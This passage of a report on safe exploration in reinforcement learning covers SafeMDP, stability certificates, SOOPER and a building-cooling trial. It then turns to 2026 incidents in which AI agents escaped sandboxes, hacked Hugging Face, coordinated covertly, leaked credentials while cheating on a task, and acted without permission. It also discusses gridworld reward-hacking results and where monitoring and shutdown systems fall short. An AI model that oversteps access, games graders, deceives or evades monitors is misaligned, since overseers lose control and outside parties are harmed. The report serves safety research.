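Here d is the distance between the two places, L is the fastest rate at which safety can change with distance, and h is the minimum acceptable value. Suppose l, the lowest plausible safety value where the agent stands, is 6, L is 2 per metre and h is 0. Everything within 3 metres is then safe. If the agent moves to the edge of that circle and finds that l is 4 there, it can go another 2 metres.

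The algorithm, SafeMDP, repeats four steps.

1. It marks the places that the measurements show to be safe.
2. It keeps only those that the agent can reach from its current safe region and return from, passing through safe places all the way.
3. Among those that could enlarge the region, it picks the place it knows least about.
4. It sends the agent there by the shortest safe path, takes a measurement and starts again.

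The theorem guarantees, with a chosen high probability, that the agent never enters an unsafe place and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, to within a chosen accuracy. It assumes that the agent's moves always go as planned and that only the safety of each place is unknown.

The test used a 120 by 70 metre area, divided into one-metre squares, in the same part of Mars as the earlier test. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and the safety threshold corresponded to a slope of 25 degrees. SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds. A version that checked slopes but not the return route got stuck, and a version that checked the return route but not slopes attempted an unsafe slope, as did random exploration. A cautious version that ignored step 3 stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

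In the test, Turchetta and colleagues found the theorem's margins too conservative and used a fixed margin instead. This gives a weaker guarantee because it aims at safety in each round separately. If each of 525 rounds carried an independent risk of 0.1%, the chance of at least one unsafe step would be about 41%. The researchers also had to tune the model's settings so that the rover would both stay safe and explore.

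### Certificates of stability

A moving machine can be in danger even when its current position is harmless, because it may be going too fast to stop. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) therefore defines the safe region as the set of states from which the current policy always brings the machine back to a resting point. This region changes whenever the policy changes.

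They use a Lyapunov function, which gives each state a number, much like height in a bowl, with zero at the resting point. If x is the state, π the policy, f the machine's response and v the Lyapunov function, the condition is

v( f(x, π(x)) ) < v(x) for every state with 0 < v(x) ≤ c

If this condition holds, each step takes the machine further down the bowl, so it can never leave the region below height c. The learner doesn't know f exactly, so it uses a rough physical model corrected with a Gaussian process and requires even the worst plausible next state to be lower. It then collects data only where the machine will stay in the region, improves the model, and looks for a policy with a larger region.

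The team tried this on a simulated pendulum that has to balance upright, with a motor too weak to bring it back up once it tilts beyond a certain angle. The initial model had the wrong mass and no friction, so the starting policy was safe only for small tilts. After 50 measurements, the safe region was much larger and the pendulum had never fallen.

Berkenkamp and colleagues check the condition on a grid of states, which limits the method to small problems. With 100 points per dimension, a pendulum described by its angle and speed needs 10,000 checks, and a machine with 12 such variables needs 10²⁴. The proof also assumes continuity, meaning that a small change in state or action has a limited effect. A floor with a sudden drop breaks this assumption. So does much of computing, where changing one character in a shell command can delete somebody's work instead of clearing a temporary folder.

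### Starting from a cautious policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), also at ETH Zurich, point out in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that the stability method relies on manual resets as well as a grid. Their algorithm, SOOPER, needs only a policy that is already safe, even if it performs poorly. Such a policy can come from a simulator or recorded data. This policy serves as a fallback, much like the braking policy in Bastani's shield, and as the baseline the new policy has to beat.

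The algorithm tracks the cost so far, like the budget in *Saute RL*. Before each action, it estimates the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy for the rest of the episode. It raises this estimate where its model of the environment is uncertain. If the total is below the budget, the new policy acts. Otherwise, the cautious policy takes over.

Suppose the budget is 10 and the robot has used 6. The proposed action costs 1, and the cautious policy would then add 2, for a total of 9, so the action goes ahead. The robot has now used 7, and if the next proposed action would bring the total to 10.5, the cautious policy takes over and finishes at about 9.

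The new policy trains inside the learned model of the environment, where its mistakes do no harm. An imagined episode ends when the cautious policy would have taken over, and the new policy receives the reward that the cautious policy would be expected to earn from that point. It therefore learns to avoid a takeover wherever it can safely earn more. A bonus for visiting uncertain states makes the model more accurate, so the algorithm uses the cautious policy less often as training goes on.

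In five simulated tasks, each with different physics from the simulator that produced the cautious policy, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout. SOOPER also trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five repetitions, the car about doubled the reward of its starting policy and stayed within the limit throughout.

The guarantee limits expected cumulative cost, and a limit on an average doesn't rule out a rare disaster. Wendl and colleagues list limits on reaching particular states as future work, along with learning in a single run without resets. The cautious policy must also be safe under every model of the environment that the learner considers plausible, and someone has to ensure this before learning begins.

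### Cooling two buildings

The best-documented use outside a laboratory is in air conditioning. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports live experiments by DeepMind, Google and Trane Technologies, a provider of building management systems. The experiments took place at a university campus and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the learning system chose target values for the cooling plant, such as the chilled water temperature, and it was rewarded for using less energy.

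The limits came from discussions with Trane and the buildings' facility managers and from the team's earlier experience. The system was never allowed to break the 59 limits on the settings themselves. Another 24 applied to later sensor readings, which the system could only predict, and small violations of these were acceptable. The managers could easily say whether a given situation broke a rule, but they had never needed to list all their rules precisely. Some combinations of limits left no permitted setting until the team and the managers revised them.

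Each decision went through these steps.

1. The system generated about 100,000 combinations of settings that obeyed the 59 limits.
2. A group of neural networks predicted the energy use and the 24 limited readings for each combination. The system discarded any combination whose predicted reading, plus a margin for disagreement among the networks, broke a limit.
3. Usually it chose the remaining combination with the lowest cautious estimate of energy use. In a set share of decisions it explored, favouring combinations that might save more energy than the average prediction suggested.
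4. The building's own management system ran its safety checks and could alter the settings before they reached the equipment.

The system therefore explored only settings that the networks predicted to be safe. If none were left, control returned to the building's ordinary rule-based controller, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The team also excluded decisions about the order in which the chillers switch on and off, because their effects last for weeks.

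The system used about 9% less energy than the ordinary controller on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use complex. For three months at each site, the two controllers ran on alternate days, and the team compared hours with similar weather and demand. The team had tuned the ordinary controller beforehand, so the saving in a typical building might be larger. The learning system met the limits on sensor readings most of the time, about as often as the ordinary controller did.

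Luo and colleagues needed exploration because the ordinary controller's records contained little variety. Networks trained on those records tended to ignore the settings and predict from weather and demand alone, which made them useless for choosing settings. The team also found it very hard to get anyone to name a penalty for breaking a limit, which supports Ray and colleagues' case for using limits instead of penalties. The experiments were too short to test the safety measures one at a time, so it is unclear which ones mattered.

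The figures apply only to these two buildings. The core algorithm resembles the one Google used to cool its data centres, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* doesn't count the data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning without a public primary source. It also describes the work at the two buildings as field experiments, not a lasting deployment.

### Conditions for exploring safely

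The cooling system could explore because sensors showed when something was going wrong, a proven controller could take over at any moment, and the building recovered from a bad choice. Each condition matters separately. The Road Runner agent had a fallback, since the Blocker could always choose another action, but the Blocker didn't recognise the danger in the corner. The unconstrained Mars rover could measure the slopes around it accurately and still drove into a crater with no way out.

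Reversibility may be the hardest condition to meet outside a simulator. An overheated room can be cooled again, but an agent can't take back a message it has sent to a stranger. For irreversible actions, a fallback has to take over before the agent acts, and the cost must be recognisable from the proposed action alone. A developer who can't arrange this can still limit what the agent can access, as the cooling team did when it withheld control of the chiller sequence.

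## OpenAI's 2026 incidents and training pauses

At least twice in 2026, OpenAI's agents got past restrictions on what they could reach during testing and training. The first incident, in July, happened during an evaluation, which measures a model without updating it. The second, on 20 September, happened during reinforcement learning, so it is the clearer case of unsafe exploration.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Stage |
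|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets | Testing |
| 7 August | OpenAI slows work on Astra, a model it had not yet released | Development |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning | Training |
| 20 September | A research model reaches the internet from a restricted environment | Training |
| 25 September | OpenAI announces a second pause, for its most capable models | Training, testing and use with tools |
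| 28 September | OpenAI publishes guidelines for deciding whether a training run may continue | Training |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay to its next large model | Training |

### The July break-in

The July evaluation tested the cybersecurity skills of a research model that OpenAI used only internally. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), agents running on this model left an environment meant to isolate them from the internet, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials for its platform. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data. The agents also hacked four other services, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name.

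METR (2026), a research group that investigated the attack with data from OpenAI, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents joined the attack. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes the break-in as reconnaissance to work out how to cheat on the evaluation without getting caught. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

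More than 30 hours passed between the first escape and the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August dates the attack to 11–13 July. The company traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI was not running its monitors for misaligned behaviour in these evaluations. It had concentrated them on internal use and on its largest reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work.

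### The August pause

Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored a more limited way to run code and checked the remaining jobs one by one.

A separate concern arose on 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out that its Astra model had critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in the company's risk framework, and slowed the model's development. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Astra had no part in the Hugging Face attack.

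On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller runs continued. The incident that led to the pause happened in testing.

Anthropic had a similar problem when its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports. Anthropic announced in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

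### The escape on 20 September

About a month after OpenAI announced its new safeguards, an internal research model found a gap in the network restrictions during training. It was trying to answer a research question, and it used the gap to contact a chatbot on the public internet.

The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

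The second pause was broader than the first, covering training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools. It lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on a later OpenAI post. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model that had escaped, and instead planned a fresh run with further alignment work. That was prudent, because a model may keep a habit from training even after engineers close the gap.

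On the day it announced the pause, OpenAI also disclosed smaller incidents. One internal model published a researcher's access token in a public code repository while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task. Agents used developer keys they had found online to access US Census Bureau data. OpenAI did not confirm a claim that its agents had tried to break into an Education Department website.

A few days later, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. OpenAI said this case differed from that of the models in the September pause.

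### A sandbox as a simulator

Accidents in Safety Gym were harmless because they were simulated. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the sandbox, an isolated environment where a model can run code without affecting other systems. The August requirements included stronger sandboxes, fewer standing privileges, and networks in which a single compromised job could not open a path to the internet.

By November OpenAI had gone further, committing in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) to train frontier models with no live internet access. Sandboxes restrict what a model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and a network perimeter cuts the cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out so that engineers can find the gaps first.

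A simulated robot can't leave its simulator because the simulator has no action for doing so. A sandbox for language models runs on real computers connected to others, and its safety depends on barriers that a capable model may learn to defeat. After July, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

Cutting off the internet also limits what the model can learn. The Mars rovers and the cooling systems needed real measurements to improve, and an agent that trains only on stored web pages gets no practice with live websites. OpenAI accepts this loss during training and gives models wider access in later stages, after a safety review.

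### Monitors and the human blocker

In Saunders and colleagues' experiments, a person, and later a neural network, checked every action before the agent could carry it out. OpenAI's monitors also check for forbidden behaviour, but most of the response comes after the agent has acted.

The system that OpenAI described in August worked in stages.

1. Classifiers inspected the model's internal activity at every token it produced.
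2. They passed suspicious cases to automated investigators, which used more computation and examined tool calls, reasoning and the whole sequence of activity.
3. The system aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing.
4. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it paged the safety, security and research teams. If they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity.

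The two 30-minute periods could add up to an hour between the first sign of trouble and a pause. An agent that makes one tool call every ten seconds makes 360 calls in that time. The delay matters little for an attack that takes 30 hours to prepare, but it is too long to stop a command that deletes a database.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computation as the monitored models used to produce their output, though the figure varied widely between jobs. Saunders and colleagues worried that monitoring would take years of human time, and OpenAI has replaced most of that time with computation.

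The design had changed by the time OpenAI published *How we detect frontier model misalignment* on 29 October 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, frontier reinforcement learning runs now skip the token-level classifiers and go straight to a second model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. This happens at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI was moving towards a review at least every 30 minutes.

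The classifiers still screen other traffic first, and OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of what they let through. If the classifiers miss one kind of misbehaviour entirely, each instance has a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer, and 59 instances are needed for a 95% chance that at least one does. The sample can therefore reveal misbehaviour that the classifiers miss often, but it offers little protection against something that happens once.

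OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the recorded activity from July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that this was the company's own reconstruction, with no published independent validation. The developers also knew about the incident when they built the system. The September alert is better evidence because it concerned an escape that nobody had planned.

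### Penalties for exploits

Constrained reinforcement learning would assign a cost to an escape attempt and train the policy under a limit on that cost. OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September take a simpler approach. Under these guidelines, The Indian Express reports, developers should clean their training data so that it does not reward exploits, and adjust the graders (the programs or models that score the agent's work) to penalise attempts to hack the environment.

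The penalty needed to deter cheating depends on how often the grader detects it. Suppose a task is too hard for the model to solve honestly, and an undetected cheat earns 1 point. If the grader detects 90% of cheats, a penalty of more than 0.11 makes cheating unprofitable on average. The penalty must exceed 1 if the grader detects half of them, and 9 if it detects one in ten. The developer rarely knows the detection rate, especially for new exploits.

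A limit on measured cost would adjust the penalty automatically but would depend on the same detection. Undetected exploits add nothing to the measured cost, so the penalty multiplier would fall as the model became better at hiding them.

The guidelines also keep the graders from seeing the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. If a grader punished a plan to cheat, the model could learn to cheat without writing the plan down, and monitors that read the reasoning would lose one of their best sources of evidence. OpenAI therefore keeps some of the signals it uses for detection out of training. Ordinary constrained reinforcement learning has no such separation, because a robot's contact sensor does not become less accurate when the robot learns from it.

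### Stopping a run

Shields and safe exploration methods often have a fallback, such as a braking policy or a building's ordinary controller. OpenAI's fallback is to stop the model. This fallback did not work automatically in September, and the company has since built a central system to do this.

OpenAI's *Control Room* connects to every job that produces model output in the research infrastructure. It stops the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the control system itself goes down. Because the control is part of the shared infrastructure, research teams don't each have to build their own shutdown. With the September response times, such a stop could have ended the run in about 19 minutes if the person who acknowledged the alert had decided at once to intervene.

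Stopping an agent is a weaker fallback than braking a car, because a program the agent has already started on someone else's server may keep running. This fallback therefore depends on the isolation and the monitors.

### Permission to continue

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

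Several senior people would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers responsible for a run would also answer for its incidents in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. Developers would store agents' transcripts where nobody could alter them. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release.

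The closest counterpart in safe exploration is the requirement to establish safety before learning begins. SafeMDP must start from a state known to be safe, and SOOPER needs a cautious policy already checked for safety. A safety case replaces the formal assumption with a written argument and its readers' judgement. It can therefore cover a system that nobody can model exactly, but it gives no bound on the probability of an accident.

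On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose first assessments concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

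OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, describes monitoring during training as one of the company's ways to measure alignment. OpenAI tracks flags for misaligned behaviour during a run and uses them to help decide whether to continue it. This is fairly close to measuring the expected cost of a policy, but people weigh the result, whereas a constrained algorithm would compare it with a stated limit and adjust the next update accordingly.

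InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that at the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities and called for proof of adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a threshold. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, so they would limit capability, whereas a CMDP limits harm. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning.

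Anthropic's latest delay was also a precaution. The company postponed pre-training, the long first stage of learning from text, for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, insisted no safety incident had caused the delay. The company wanted stronger safeguards first, and it continued smaller research runs.

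### Where these measures came from

OpenAI's August post does not mention constrained or safe reinforcement learning. Its terms, including defence in depth, standing privileges and red-teaming, come from computer security. Safety cases have a separate history in safety-critical industries, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces in its study of safety cases for frontier AI.

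The companies therefore seem to have arrived at these measures separately, although both had knowledge of the older work. OpenAI published Safety Gym in 2019, and Amodei co-authored both the paper on that benchmark and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. But when agents escaped in 2026, security engineers produced most of the published response.

### Language models in the AI Safety Gridworlds

In June 2026, Çağatan and Zhao's *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* tested language models in the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles that safety researchers designed for reinforcement learning in 2017. The agent receives an observed reward, while a hidden score measures whether it did what the designer wanted.

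They trained four sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The models received the grid as text and output a move at each step. The training method, GRPO, ran four attempts from the same starting point and made the better ones more likely.

| Environment | Safe behaviour | Result at 7 billion | Result at 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | Avoid a forbidden shortcut even when nobody is watching | Observed about 25, hidden about 10 in two of three runs | Observed about 40, hidden about 25 |
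| Boat Race | Complete laps instead of collecting points on one tile | Observed about 22, hidden about 0 | Observed about 22, hidden about 0 |
| Island Navigation | Reach the goal without entering the water | Headed for the water | One run near the maximum, others unstable |
| Distributional Shift | Cope with a changed layout | Learned the task | Learned the task |

Before training, all four models scored near the floor in every environment and showed no such gap between observed and hidden reward, so reinforcement learning produced it. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to the models' initial competence. A language model can read the grid and head for the nearest reward from the start, so it settles on a rewarding shortcut before it has tried the safe route. An untrained robot moves haphazardly and may find the safe route by accident.

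Using a larger model did not help because it found the shortcut at least as quickly. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking the safe route, only about 0.4% of groups of four contain it, and GRPO cannot reinforce a route that no attempt in the group has taken. Scoring individual steps and giving the model a longer record of past moves did not change the outcome. A prompt to explore delayed the outcome but did not prevent it. A small reward for randomness had no useful effect, and one ten times larger reduced the model's output to nonsense.

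The explanation is probably incomplete. In Boat Race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model with no extra training, completed laps and earned an observed reward of 24, against about 22 for the trained models that went back and forth on one tile. If the figures are comparable, completing laps earned barely more reward than cheating. In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns more reward when the supervisor is away, so a reward-maximising agent would use it even if it explored perfectly. Both environments lacked a cost for the unwanted behaviour.

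Island Navigation is different because its observed reward is the safety measure, yet training still went wrong, at least in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The smaller models mistook water for the goal. Entering the water also ended the episode and avoided the small penalty for each further step, so entering it early scored better than wandering for a long time.

These are toy problems, and the two 14-billion-parameter runs on Absent Supervisor and Boat Race stopped before training had fully settled. Çağatan and Zhao regard transfer to agents that use tools or write code as an important next step. They didn't test a separate cost with a limit, the natural remedy from constrained reinforcement learning.

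### Containment or a missing cost

On one reading of the 2026 incidents, containment was the right response because nobody could have specified the costs. Unlike a sandbox, a cost function has to name the harm beforehand, and it is hard to imagine a designer listing an improvised message board for 1,200 agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier case, in which a long-running model failed during internal use in ways that the company's evaluations had not covered. OpenAI paused access until it had built new evaluations and monitoring. Çağatan and Zhao similarly argue that listing every safe action would reduce the system to a set of handwritten rules.

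The July attack also supports this reading because it happened in a test, where a cost term could have helped only if earlier training had already made the model more careful. Even during training, a penalty for escaping can affect the model only after it has first tried to escape.

The other reading is that the most important harm was easy to specify. Connecting to an address outside an approved list and using a credential the task did not supply are both definite events, and network logs can record them about as exactly as Safety Gym records contact with a vase. OpenAI's investigators already look for unauthorised access and data theft, and Goodfire has built probes that detect reward hacking from a model's internal activity. A developer could count attempts at such actions in a sandbox that blocks them, and train the model under a limit on how often it makes them.

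Using every detector in this way would be a mistake, because the model could learn to get past a learned detector, as the Road Runner agent did. Records of blocked connections are a better source for a cost, because the model can't influence them by its wording. The developer could then keep the monitors that read the model's reasoning out of the reward.

Containment would have been necessary under either reading, but only the second explains why agents kept trying. The number of escapes is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. If a model makes a million attempts during training and the barriers stop 99.99% of them, about 100 get through. With the same barriers, cutting the attempts to 10,000 would reduce that to about one. OpenAI's plan to penalise exploits aims to reduce the number of attempts, but the company has not published a target.
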